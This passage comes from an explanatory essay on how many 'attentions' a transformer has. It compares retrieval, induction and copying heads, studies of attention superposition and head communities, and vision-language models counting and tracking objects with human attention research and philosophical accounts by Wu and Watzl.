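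In each model, only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on the test below 50%, while masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, in San Francisco. With some of the retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, it answered fluently but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. The heads therefore seem to retrieve different, overlapping pieces of the sentence.

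When an unaltered model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. Masking the retrieval heads also hurt performance when a model reasoned step by step in writing, which requires it to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. Masking made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

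Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. Between 41.5% and 57.6% of each model's retrieval heads met the definition in all five languages. They used a lower threshold, 0.01 instead of 0.1, so 183 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B counted as retrieval heads in at least one language.

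They also looked for heads that attend to a word in one language as the model writes its translation in another. These "retrieval-transition heads" are mostly in the middle layers, and only about 10 of the top 25 in Qwen2.5 7B were also among its top 25 retrieval heads. Masking 25 of them in Llama lowered its average accuracy on two reasoning tests by 37.3 percentage points, compared with 19.5 for 25 ordinary retrieval heads. On maths problems in four languages, the results were:

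| Heads masked in Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| 25 random heads | 52.0% |
| 25 retrieval heads | 38.9% |
| 25 retrieval-transition heads | 6.7% |

Accuracy collapsed even when the problem and answer were both in English and the model had nothing to translate. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that models reason in a form that is partly independent of language and need these heads to put that reasoning into words. But masking the heads often made the output incoherent. Among the German multiple-choice questions that Qwen got wrong under both kinds of masking, incoherence accounted for 64% of the failures with transition heads masked and 13% with retrieval heads masked. Much of the damage may therefore be to the model's general ability to write.

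### Concentrated in one model, spread out in another

Models can also differ in how many heads share a copying job. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied how three small models give the final answer to a maths problem after writing out a solution, and found that they mostly copy the last number in the solution. When Liu added a wrong number at the end, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B gave it as their answer 87 to 95% of the time, even though the correct result came just before it. Gemma-2-2B usually did not.

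Liu ranked each model's heads by how much they attended to the correct answer in the written solution, and set the output of the top five to zero. Llama's accuracy fell from 99% to 79%, while removing five random heads had no effect. None of Llama's 21 wrong answers was a number copied from the solution, and 14 were two or three times the correct answer. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 100% and collapsed only after Liu had removed about 17 of its 336 heads. Removing a single head lowered Gemma's accuracy by 19.4 points, but removing its top five together lowered it by only 4.9.

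The contrast between the models depends partly on the method. When Liu replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, Llama's score fell by at most 6.5 points, Qwen's fell by 33.5 with 20 heads replaced, and Gemma's fell by only 0.5 when its most important head was replaced. Both methods support the finding that Qwen spreads the job over many heads. Llama's reliance on a few heads is less certain, and even with those five heads set to zero, it still got about four in five answers right.

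## Whether the head is the right unit to count

Liu had to remove about 17 heads before Qwen2.5-1.5B lost the ability to copy an answer. We could say that the model attends to the answer 17 times, or that it attends once, using 17 heads. We can't choose between these descriptions from the architecture alone, because a transformer adds its heads' outputs together.

Suppose one direction in the residual stream makes "Mary" more likely. Three heads that add 2, 1 and 0.5 along that direction have the same effect on later layers as one head that adds 3.5. One head can also do several jobs. A head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers at each position, so its output can vary along 64 independent directions. But it has only one set of attention weights per position, so everything it adds there comes from the same mixture of tokens.

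### Attention superposition

According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a model has more units of attention than heads, with some units spread over several heads and several units packed into one head. A unit here is a single operation that moves one kind of information between certain kinds of tokens. The name comes from research on neurons, where a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

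*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists some evidence for the hypothesis. "Successor heads", for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also help with acronyms and comparing numbers. The paper also cites a constructed example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) in which two heads hold five units.

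*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that, in a toy model, a single head gave each pair of features its own direction as long as there was room. With too many pairs, those with the highest scores kept their own directions, while most of the others shared the weakest one, so the head could confuse those pairs with one another.

To find such units in real models, He and colleagues trained a replacement for each attention layer. The replacement is made of thousands of tiny heads and learns to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input. Each tiny head reads one number from each position, instead of 64 or more, and can write along only one direction in the residual stream. Only the most active tiny heads contribute at each position, which encourages them to specialise. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads like GPT-2 small, about 6,000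 tiny heads replaced the 12 heads in each layer, and 64 contributed at each position.

Many of the units are narrower versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", and two induction heads shared that work almost equally in the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, three units together pick out the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

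He and colleagues report in the main text of their paper that about a quarter of units are spread over several heads. The figure is higher in their appendix, where they counted how many original heads it took to account for more than 90% of each unit. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more.

The total of 6,000 is less informative than it seems, because the researchers chose it in advance and most of the units were inactive. In one test, the replacement left about 11% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. The units also share queries and keys in groups of 64, so a layer's 6,000 units compute only 96 separate sets of attention weights.

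One result favours the head as the unit to count. The replacement did much worse when it had fewer separate sets of weights than the original layer had heads. Pruned models can do without many heads, but the replacement had to reproduce the layer's whole output, including parts that may hardly affect the model's predictions.

### When a better head makes a worse network

If heads worked independently, improving one should improve the model. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this in a transformer with two layers of eight heads each (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). The model saw two handwritten characters with their labels and then had to label a third. By the end of training, all eight heads in the second layer attended to the right label and copied it, but on average they put only about 80% of their attention weight on it.

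The researchers sharpened one head at a time by lowering the temperature of its softmax, which is the same as multiplying its scores by a number greater than 1. For example, scores of 1.4 and 0 for the two labels give weights of 0.80 and 0.20. Doubling the scores changes the weights to 0.94 and 0.06.

Sharpening a head improved its accuracy when it was the only active head in its layer, but often made the whole network worse when all the heads were active. The heads also behaved quite differently from one another on individual examples, although their averages looked the same. Training seems to have adjusted each head to the outputs of the others, so a change that improves one head on its own can make their combined output worse.

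Singh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The model had to store labels for 12,800 character classes in heads with only eight dimensions each, which may have forced an unusual amount of overlap. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that the contributions of induction heads were additive.

### Communities of heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for groups of heads that work together, using only a model's learned matrices. (A different Wang led the study of the "Mary" circuit.) Each head reads from some directions in the residual stream and writes along others. If an earlier head's matrix for writing is W and a later head's matrix for reading is R, their coupling is

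C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C runs from 0 to 1. If one head writes along a single direction and the other reads along a single direction, C is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. Random matrices would give an average C² of 1/768 in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers.

Wang selected 1,051 unusually strong connections from the 28,512 possible between GPT-2 small's heads. A clustering algorithm then sorted 133 of the 144 heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, and the other 11 stayed outside the main network. Every community spans at least eight of the 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contains the five strongest induction heads and two of the three name movers, although Wang gave the algorithm no information about what any head does. The boundaries between communities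 are not sharp, as some heads changed groups across ten runs, and the algorithm found five communities in nine runs and six in the other.

To test whether the community matters for copying, Wang showed models 128 random tokens twice and measured how much better they predicted the second copy. Wang then replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their averages. The table shows how much of the copying ability this destroyed:

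| Model | Community size | Five strongest induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
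| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced copying by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model, but never abolished it. Wang takes this as a sign that other heads compensate, as backup heads do in the "Mary" circuit. Some of the larger models may also have more than five important induction heads.

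The results for GPT-2 small and medium are convincing, because removing the community destroyed nearly all of the ability, while removing the same number of random heads destroyed almost none. GPT-Neo provides no such evidence, because random removals did nearly as much damage as removing the community. The model seems to break easily whichever heads are missing. The highest figure for the five induction heads, 63.7%, comes from this model and is equally doubtful.

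The controls also complicate the results for two larger models. In GPT-2 large, removing random heads destroyed a fifth or more of the ability, and removing the community made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. (A figure above 100% means the model predicted the second copy worse than the first.) In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so large that Wang could match it layer by layer only by including 222 of the community's own heads in the control group. Removing random heads from outside the community destroyed just 2.9% of the ability, but many of those heads must have come from other layers. The comparison therefore can't fully separate the importance of the community from that of its layers.

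The heads in GPT-2 small's community overlap heavily in function. Removing one previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the ability, and removing the 24 other heads outside the five induction heads destroyed 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. A researcher who tested these heads one at a time would have dismissed most of them as unimportant.

Wang points out that the map shows which heads could communicate, not which ones do on a given text. The removals also tested only one ability and one community per model. GPT-2 small's other four communities may have their own functions, or they may be artifacts of the algorithm.

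Copying also depends on the residual stream, which the heads share. When Wang deleted two directions from GPT-2 small's residual stream, the model lost 92.3% of its ability to copy, whereas deleting two random directions removed only 0.2%. But the first deletion also made the model's perplexity on ordinary text about five times as high, so the damage was not limited to copying.

### Many heads for a single target

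Vaswani and colleagues used several heads so that a model could take different information from different places. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* shows mathematically that several small heads can outperform one large head even when every token has only one target to attend to.

The argument starts from the fact that a model knows far more tokens than its vectors have numbers, so the vectors for different tokens overlap. When a head compares a query with a key, these overlaps add noise. If a model has m items and vectors of d numbers, and a head with keys of size dₖ handles B targets, the noise is roughly

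(B / d) × √(dₖ log m)

The score for a correct match grows in proportion to dₖ. To keep the noise below a fixed fraction of that score, dₖ has to be at least proportional to (B / d)² log m.

Suppose there are eight times as many items as numbers in each vector. Ignoring constants, a single head must handle all the targets, so B / d is 8 and the head needs keys of size 64 log m. Eight heads can each handle an eighth of the targets, so B / d is 1 for each head and each needs keys of size log m. Their combined key size is 8 log m, an eighth of the single head's.

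This calculation covers one way of constructing a head, and a better-designed single head might do better. It also uses a simplified rule that takes the highest score from any head. With an ordinary softmax, the advantage is smaller but remains when there are many more items than numbers in each vector.

An experiment with a full transformer layer supports the argument. The layer used GPT-2's token vectors and had to answer questions about 6,144 items, where each question required information from only one position in the text. With a total key size of 256 or 512, single-head versions either failed completely or stopped improving at about 81% accuracy. Versions with several heads came close to perfect accuracy at 512. With a total key size of only 64, however, splitting into eight heads left each head with eight numbers, too few to work well.

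A model can therefore benefit from many heads without having many things to attend to at once, so the number of heads is a poor guide to the number of targets.

### Six counts for one network

The number of attentions depends heavily on the unit counted, even in a small network. In the table below, the community count is for GPT-2 small and the count of finer units is for Pythia-160M, both of which have 12 layers of 12 heads.

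| Unit | Count | What determines the count |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting (one head at one position) | 144 per token, or 144,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens | The design and the length of the text |
| Head | 144 | The design |
| Finer unit | About 74,000, of which 768 contribute at any position | The size researchers chose for the replacement layers |
| Community | 5, with 11 heads left over | The strength of the connections and the clustering algorithm |
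| Layer | 12 | The design |
| Model | 1 | The design |

The set of attention weights that one head computes at one position is the best candidate for a single act of selection, because tokens compete for weight only within that set. A head count measures how many separate mechanisms produce these sets. Heads are easy to remove, which is probably one reason so much research uses them.

Neither count matches the number of jobs the network does. Finer units and communities come closer, but finer units split heads while communities group them. The "you" unit is narrower than either of the heads that share it, while the copying community includes 30 heads across most of the network's depth. The numbers of units and communities also change with the researchers' settings. A layer is a natural unit of timing because its heads run in parallel, but it combines heads with unrelated jobs. Treating the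 whole model as one attention ignores that its heads can favour different tokens at the same moment.

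## What each added target costs in people and in transformers

The number of attentions depends on what we count as one attention, so a comparison between people and models needs something we can measure in both. We can test whether selecting another item weakens the selection of the first.

### One head or four

If four tokens in a text match a head's query equally well and no others match at all, the head gives each of the four a weight of 0.25. With n equal matches, each gets 1/n. Adamian and Andersen tested the same rule in people tracking several discs.

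Four heads can avoid this loss because each head has its own total weight to distribute, as in the "Mary met John" example. If each head has learned to match a different token, each of the four tokens can get a weight of nearly 1 from its own head. A fifth head could select a fifth token without taking any weight from the other four.

The heads have to be able to distinguish the tokens, however, and each head computes its weights without access to those of the other heads in its layer. *Multi-Token Attention* (2025) gives the example of searching for a sentence that mentions both "Alice" and "rabbit". A separate head can find each word, but standard attention can't combine the two heads' weights to pick out a sentence with both, so a later layer has to do that from the heads' outputs.

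The 1/n rule also assumes that the head is sharply focused. Suppose 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0. A match that scores 10 gets a weight of 0.96 on its own and 0.25 as one of four equal matches. A match that scores only 5 gets 0.13 on its own and 0.09 as one of four. A match loses less weight in the unfocused head because most of the weight was already on the other tokens.

Distractors take weight too. With a million other tokens instead of 1,000, the single match with a score of 10 gets a weight of only 0.02. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes poor retrieval from very large document collections to this dilution. One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Going from 1,000 to a million doubles that logarithm, so the match would score 20 and get a weight above 0.99. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*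 (2026) points out that repeated passages can also shift a head's attention when no individual score has changed.

In Adamian and colleagues' tracking experiment, extra distractors did not reduce the brain's enhancement of each target, so people seem to differ from a softmax head here.

### Weights, influence and shared space

The softmax formula guarantees that equal matches divide a head's weight equally. No such rule applies to the brain, so researchers have to measure how much attention enhances the response to each target. The total enhancement could grow or shrink as targets are added.

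Tokens don't have to compete for weight in a language model either. According to *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026), linear attention computes each token's weight independently, so a second match doesn't reduce the weight on the first. But the weights then spread so widely that it becomes harder for models to retrieve one particular item. Some of what a softmax head loses when a target is added therefore comes from the same competition that lets it focus on one.

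A smaller weight doesn't always mean less influence. A weight of 0.25 on a value of 8 contributes as much to a head's output as a weight of 1 on a value of 2. Attention sinks are an extreme case of this mismatch between weight and influence, because they receive large weights but have almost no effect.

Separate heads also share the residual stream, whose width is fixed. Suppose n heads each add a vector of length 1, in a random direction, to a stream 768 numbers wide, as in GPT-2 small. A later component that reads one of these vectors also picks up noise from the others, typically √((n − 1)/768). With four heads the noise is about 0.06, and with 100 it is about 0.36. An added selection therefore adds noise to the others even when it takes no weight from them, but the effect is much smaller than under the 1/n rule.

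Key size is another shared limit. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* proves that the total key size of a layer's heads must grow roughly in proportion to the number of relations the layer has to recognise, divided by the width of the stream. This limits how many relations a layer can learn, whether or not they all occur in the same text.

### Costs after perception

When people have to attend to a second target, some of the drop in their performance arises only after they have seen it. Harrison, Ling and Foster (2022), in *The cost of divided attention for detection of simple visual features*, asked people to detect faint vertical stripes on top of horizontal ones. One patch of stripes appeared on each side of the screen for 300 milliseconds. In some blocks of trials a cue showed which side mattered, and in others people had to attend to both. An eye tracker stopped any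 trial in which they looked away from the centre.

In the first experiment, each side independently had a 50% chance of containing a target. People who attended to both sides had to judge each one separately, because they learned only afterwards which side to report. In the second experiment, with different people, there was at most one target on the screen, so a single yes or no was enough. The table shows sensitivity (d′), which is 0 for someone who can't tell a target from no target:

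| Task | Attending to one side | Attending to both |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement for each side (11 people) | 2.12 | 1.59 |
| One judgement for the whole screen (12 people) | 1.80 | 1.64 |

For someone with no bias towards yes or no, the first row corresponds to a fall in accuracy from about 86% to 79%, and the second to a fall from 82% to 79%. The second fall was not statistically reliable, and it was reliably smaller than the first. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from making two judgements. Even the small remaining loss may not be perceptual, because a person monitoring two places has two chances to mistake noise for a target.

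In *Evidence for unlimited capacity processing of simple features in visual cortex*, White, Runeson and colleagues (2017) found no drop in performance in a similar task with two separate judgements. Their brain scans showed weaker responses to places that people ignored, but no reliable drop when people divided their attention. Harrison and colleagues could not explain the disagreement, though they note that their volunteers had little experience of such tasks. Earlier imaging studies, which used letters or comparisons from memory, found weaker responses when people divided their attention.

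So how much a person's performance suffers from attending to a second place depends on how they have to use the information from it. In a softmax head, a second key that matches the query as well as the first halves the first key's weight, whatever later layers do with the result.

### Counting records in a text

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the one-head arithmetic in working language models. Models from 12 groups were asked to count up to 20 short records scattered through a long text. When they answered immediately, median accuracy on texts of 1,000 tokens was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with 20.

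To see how the models did this, the researchers examined two of them, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, at the moment of answering. They measured how widely each head spread its attention among the records with

effective number = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

where pⱼ is record j's share of the weight that the head gives to records. Four equal shares give an effective number of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. In the heads most involved, the effective number averaged about 80% of the true number, so these heads attended to most of the records at once. Disabling them changed Qwen's count by 54.5% of the true number on average, compared with 4.0% for other heads in the same layers.

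The softmax makes counting this way difficult. Suppose each record's exponentiated score is 10 and those of all the other tokens add up to 10. With n records, the total weight on records is n/(n + 1). That is 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four, but 0.909 for ten and 0.917 for eleven, so larger numbers become hard to tell apart. Shan and colleagues found that neighbouring counts also moved closer together in the models' internal states as the numbers grew. Besides the weights, the models have a rough running count in the vector at each record.

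When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they listed the records one by one, and the heads that retrieved them mostly attended to the next record on the list. This raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the counts and text lengths. Each extra record then added one more step that could go wrong. If each step fails 2% of the time, a model gets all three records right 94% of the time and all 20 right 67% of the time.

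On other text tasks, the limits vary greatly between models. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), people became much less accurate at tracking a story's entities as the situation grew more complex, while two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed near maximum accuracy. Smaller models also became less accurate. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached its limit at about 132 objects when it only had to count them and at 70 to 103 when it also had to apply a rule.

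Adding items can also make some items harder to retrieve than others. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models can use an item's position in a list to retrieve the information paired with it, but that this works less well for middle items as the list grows from 3 to 20. The models then rely more on other cues.

### Searching and counting in pictures

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can do some of the tasks psychologists give people. Campbell, Rane and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024). The models always found a green circle among red circles. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as more were added. They counted up to five objects well but six or more badly, much as people do when they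 see a display only briefly.

The models counted better when every object had its own colour and shape, so a simple limit of about five slots can't explain their errors. Campbell and colleagues attributed the errors to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping each object's features together when the same vectors represent all the objects. A model that mixes up features might report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle.

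*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 1,250 people and three small Google models saw the same displays of 4 to 256 objects. The models tended to make the most errors in the same conditions as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across 18 conditions. The models answered immediately, without written reasoning, so they could not inspect the objects one after another as people do. Human-like errors can therefore occur without a single moving focus, probably because any observer finds similar objects hard to tell apart.

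The models resembled people less in the details. People were slower but more accurate when there was no target. The models tended to default to one answer, and in the hardest condition they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there. When blue circles replaced some of the yellow circles and blue squares, people found a yellow square more easily, presumably because they could ignore everything blue, but the models had more difficulty.

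Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, traced the errors to attention. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target received more attention weight than other distractors. After they trained the model to write down each object's coordinates before answering, the distractors received much less weight. The model could also count 11 to 15 objects after training on no more than ten, while a version trained to answer directly fell to 0% accuracy on the larger numbers.

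Molmo, a model its developers had already trained to point, has a set of "search heads" that control which object comes next. Replacing the attention for one object with the attention for a later one made the model skip ahead and continue from there. Many heads worked in parallel but together produced one moving focus.

More recent models have largely overcome the earlier limits by reasoning for longer. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to count one to four Ts among Ls. GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 was right 96.7% of the time, but both wrote more reasoning tokens as targets and distractors were added. On the most crowded displays, GPT-5.5 wrote over 1,000 per trial. People also seem to work harder with more targets. Their pupils widen as they track more objects, according to a review by Kamkar, Ghezloo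 and colleagues (2020), *Multiple-target tracking in human and machine vision*.

Wick concludes that the models stay accurate where people would lose count, but the experiment doesn't really show this, because people can count four objects almost at a glance and nobody tested them on these displays. The study also reports that models, unlike people, do more processing when a target is present than when it is absent. GPT-5.5 did so when searching for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, using 5.0 extra tokens per item with a target and 2.9 without. But when all the letters were black, it used 3.8 with a target and 12.5 without, which is the human pattern.

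### Following one cup among three

Moving objects were harder still. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) showed models videos of three identical cups or cards that changed places five times. In March 2026, every existing model they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. They also trained a version of the open model Molmo2 to write down the target's position every half second, and it got over 90% right.

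Liu and Lee also proved that, under a widely accepted conjecture about computation, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos unless it produces intermediate steps. Similarly, models count better when they can record their progress.

By October, the best models could do the task. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 94% of the cup videos and 96% of the card videos right, while GPT-6.1 got all of them right and solved 92.5% of a set of real cup games. Open models still did no better than guessing, but Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 28% to 100% on the artificial videos when separate tracking software followed the cups and the model only had to say which cup the ball had gone under.

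These videos have only one target, so they can't show how much a second target reduces a model's performance. The obvious next test is Pylyshyn and Storm's task, with one to five targets among identical objects.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. "Cost of adding one" refers to another target for people and to another match or selection for transformers.

| Case | Simultaneous selections | Cost of adding one | Coordination | Effect on behaviour |
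|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: one cued region | One region of adjustable size | About 15 ms per marked position | The region covers neighbouring places | Faster responses inside it |
| People: two separate places | Two, most clearly on opposite sides | Little for simple features, more with two judgements | Information can mix late | More errors when the two call for different answers |
| People: tracking | Up to about eight slow objects, hardly more than one fast one | Lower top speed, and enhancement that falls roughly as 1/n | Targets share a resource | People lose some targets |
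| People: left and right | A largely separate limit for each side | Small on the other side, large on the same side | The hemispheres hand over targets that cross | About twice as many targets when spread over both sides |
| One softmax head | Any number of tokens | Equal matches get 1/n each | Tokens compete for a total of 1 | The head passes on a blend |
| Positional and syntactic heads | One set of weights per head | No loss of weight in other heads, some noise in the stream | Training adjusts the heads together | Models can often lose many heads with little harm |
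| Induction heads | One set of weights per head at every position | Two equal earlier matches get half each | They need an earlier head's output | The model continues repeated sequences |
| Copying heads in the "Mary" circuit | Several heads at the last word | Depends on which other heads are active | Some heads steer, oppose or replace others | One name from the summed outputs |
| Models that list items before answering | Mostly one item per step | Another step, which may fail | The written list records progress | Better counting of large numbers |

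## One attention, many or none

The drop in performance when a target is added shows how much selections interfere with each other. It isn't enough to determine how many attentions a person or model has, because that also depends on what counts as attention and on who or what is attending. Philosophers and psychologists have defended views that imply one attention, many or none. They mostly had people and other animals in mind, so applying their views to transformers is an extrapolation, and the conclusions are more tentative.

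### Kinds, acts and subjects

The question of how many attentions there are can mean how many kinds there are or how many acts of attention a system is performing at once. The first is a question about whether looking for a friend, concentrating on a sum and staying alert on a night watch are all the same sort of thing. The two counts can differ. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small use the same formula, so the model makes many selections of one kind, while a person may combine several kinds of attention in a single task.

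It also matters whether a whole subject selects something or only a part of it does. Carolyn Dicey Jennings, in *The Philosophical Landscape on Attention*, points out that a coffee filter selects too, and so does a neuron that fires only for light in one place. Most researchers don't count the neuron's filtering as attention, partly because attending is something organisms do rather than neurons, and what one neuron selects need not influence the organism. A head is likewise only a part of a model, so the model doesn't necessarily attend to "Mary" when a head puts its weight on that word.

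Three cases show how the views differ: a person tracking four discs, a split-brain patient searching a display, and GPT-2 small predicting "Mary" as the next word.

Many scientific papers start from the idea that we attend because we can't process everything. Jennings traces this idea to Augustine, who contrasted people with a God who sees everything without turning from one thing to another. A standard attention head processes every token it is allowed to read, so in this one respect it is closer to Augustine's God. DeepSeek-V4's indexer fits the idea of limited capacity better. But limited capacity can't fully explain attention, since a series of simple filters would also reduce the load. Jennings notes that more developed versions of the idea also require the selection to matter for what the organism does.

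### Selecting something in order to respond to it

The philosopher Wayne Wu builds on that connection with behaviour in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*. Wu's principle is that a subject attends to anything it selects to guide a response. Wu argues that experimenters already rely on this principle. They know that Cherry's listeners attended to one message because the listeners had to select its words to repeat them. Researchers also credit bees, which have no neocortex, with attention to places because bees can respond selectively to a place. Very different mechanisms can therefore implement attention. In *What is Attention?*, Wu goes further and identifies attending to something with selecting it for action.

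Critics have looked for cases of selection without attention. Sebastian Watzl, another philosopher, gives the example of coming home and switching on the light without focusing on the switch. Wu replies that the person may be attending automatically. People make one to three rapid eye movements a second and notice few of them, so the impression that we weren't attending is weak evidence that we weren't. The reply is fair, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender can describe almost any unnoticed selection as automatic attention.

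A second dispute affects counting. People who have just spotted one target in a rapid stream often miss the next, which psychologists call the attentional blink. In one experiment, people could still judge which of two groups of circles had the larger average size during the blink. Denis Buehler took this as selection without attention. Wu answers that the experiment ruled out only focused attention, and that people were attending to a property of each group. If a whole group can be a target of attention, someone tracking four discs might be attending to one group or to four objects.

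Wu's entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science analyses attention into a subject, a mode such as vision, a target and a response. In the tracking task, one subject uses one mode to follow four targets for one task. The simplest description is a single act with four targets, but the analysis also allows counting four acts. Wu also warns against confusing attention with a resource it uses, as a car uses petrol without being petrol. When people track n discs, the brain's enhancement of each disc falls roughly as 1/n. On this view, that decline may show how the brain divides a resource among the discs, which would not tell us how many acts of attention use the resource.

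Whether a split-brain patient has one attention or two depends on the number of subjects. If surgery leaves one conscious perceiver, as the *Split brain* study concluded, one subject is searching on both sides. According to a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains* that each patient has two minds, each a subject of experience and an intentional agent. If so, each subject could be attending. Schechter adds that the patient is still "one of us", so having two minds need not make the patient two people. Wu's analysis can't be used to choose between these views because it takes the subject as given.

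GPT-2 small responds with "Mary", and 26 of its heads are known to help select that name. If the model is a subject, it plausibly attends to "Mary" once, using many heads. If it is not, its parts select the name without anyone attending to it. The bees show that a subject doesn't need a human brain, but not that a text predictor has the mental states Wu's account requires.

It is also hard to say what the model selects. Henry Taylor (2015), in *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention*, objects that many background beliefs guide our actions. A person who reaches for a can of soup relies on having a can-opener at home without attending to the can-opener. Wu replies that such a belief is only available, and that people attend to what they actually use. But a softmax head uses every token it can read, if only slightly. To apply to transformers, Wu's principle would need a threshold for how much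 a token must affect the answer. Swapping words could measure this effect, since replacing "Mary" with another name should change the answer far more often than replacing "store" with "park".

### The order of a mind

In *Structures of the Mind*, Watzl compares attention to the layout of a newspaper. Perceptions, thoughts and feelings are the stories, and attention puts some on the front page and others in small print. When someone shifts attention from a page of text to the colour of the window while still seeing both, the perceptions stay the same but their order changes.

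The basic relation between mental states is "has at least as much priority as". Two states have equal priority if the relation holds in both directions, and one has strict priority over the other if it holds in only one direction. Watzl uses the term "priority system" for a set of states connected by this relation, and thinks that each of us normally has one. On this view, a mind has one attention because it has one priority ordering, even if many states share the highest priority.

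Paul Bello, who builds computer models of attention, asked Watzl whether a person can have two focuses at the same instant. Bello was doubtful because a focus is supposed to make information available throughout the mind, so each process would receive information from both focuses and have to select which to work on. Watzl answered that split attention could mean two things. Several states could share top priority in a single system, which Watzl thinks happens in multiple object tracking, or a mind could contain several systems with no priority relations between them.

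The person tracking four discs therefore has one attention with four states at the top. Watzl expects no interference between such states, because the same background supports them all. The tracking experiments count against this, since each added target lowers the top speed at which the person can track the discs and reduces the enhancement of the others. But Watzl's structure consists of a person's mental states, not of processes in the brain. A defender could say that the discs share top priority in the person's mind while competing for resources in the visual cortex. This defence preserves the account but makes it harder to test with brain recordings.

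For the split-brain patient, we would have to ask whether anything on one side has priority over anything on the other. Watzl doubts that evidence for separate attention systems in the two hemispheres shows fully separate priority orders, because the systems usually communicate in at least some tasks. Gazzaniga's conclusion that the patients' attention remains largely integrated supports this doubt, but the two hemispheres' nearly independent searches are evidence against it. Watzl accepts that someone could build a system with separate priority orders but thinks it would work badly. In *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, Watzl explains that attention lets us adjust our behaviour flexibly by integrating information about changes in the world and in ourselves.

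Heads in a transformer often rank tokens differently. In the earlier example, one head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.71 and "John" 0.10, and another reverses these weights. With a value of 4 for "Mary" and 2 for "John", the two heads' outputs add up to 3.24 from "Mary" and 1.62 from "John", which ranks "Mary" first. But a later component that reads only the second head's output gets 0.40 from "Mary" and 1.42 from "John", which ranks "John" first. The heads are connected through the residual stream they all write to, but the ranking depends on which component reads it.

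Even a single ordering of tokens would not count as attention on Watzl's account, because the elements in that account are mental states. In another paper, Watzl describes attention as a structure of mostly intentional states, meaning states that are about something. A vector that carries information about Mary might be about her, but it would also have to be a state of the model as a subject, and nothing in the attention weights shows that it is.

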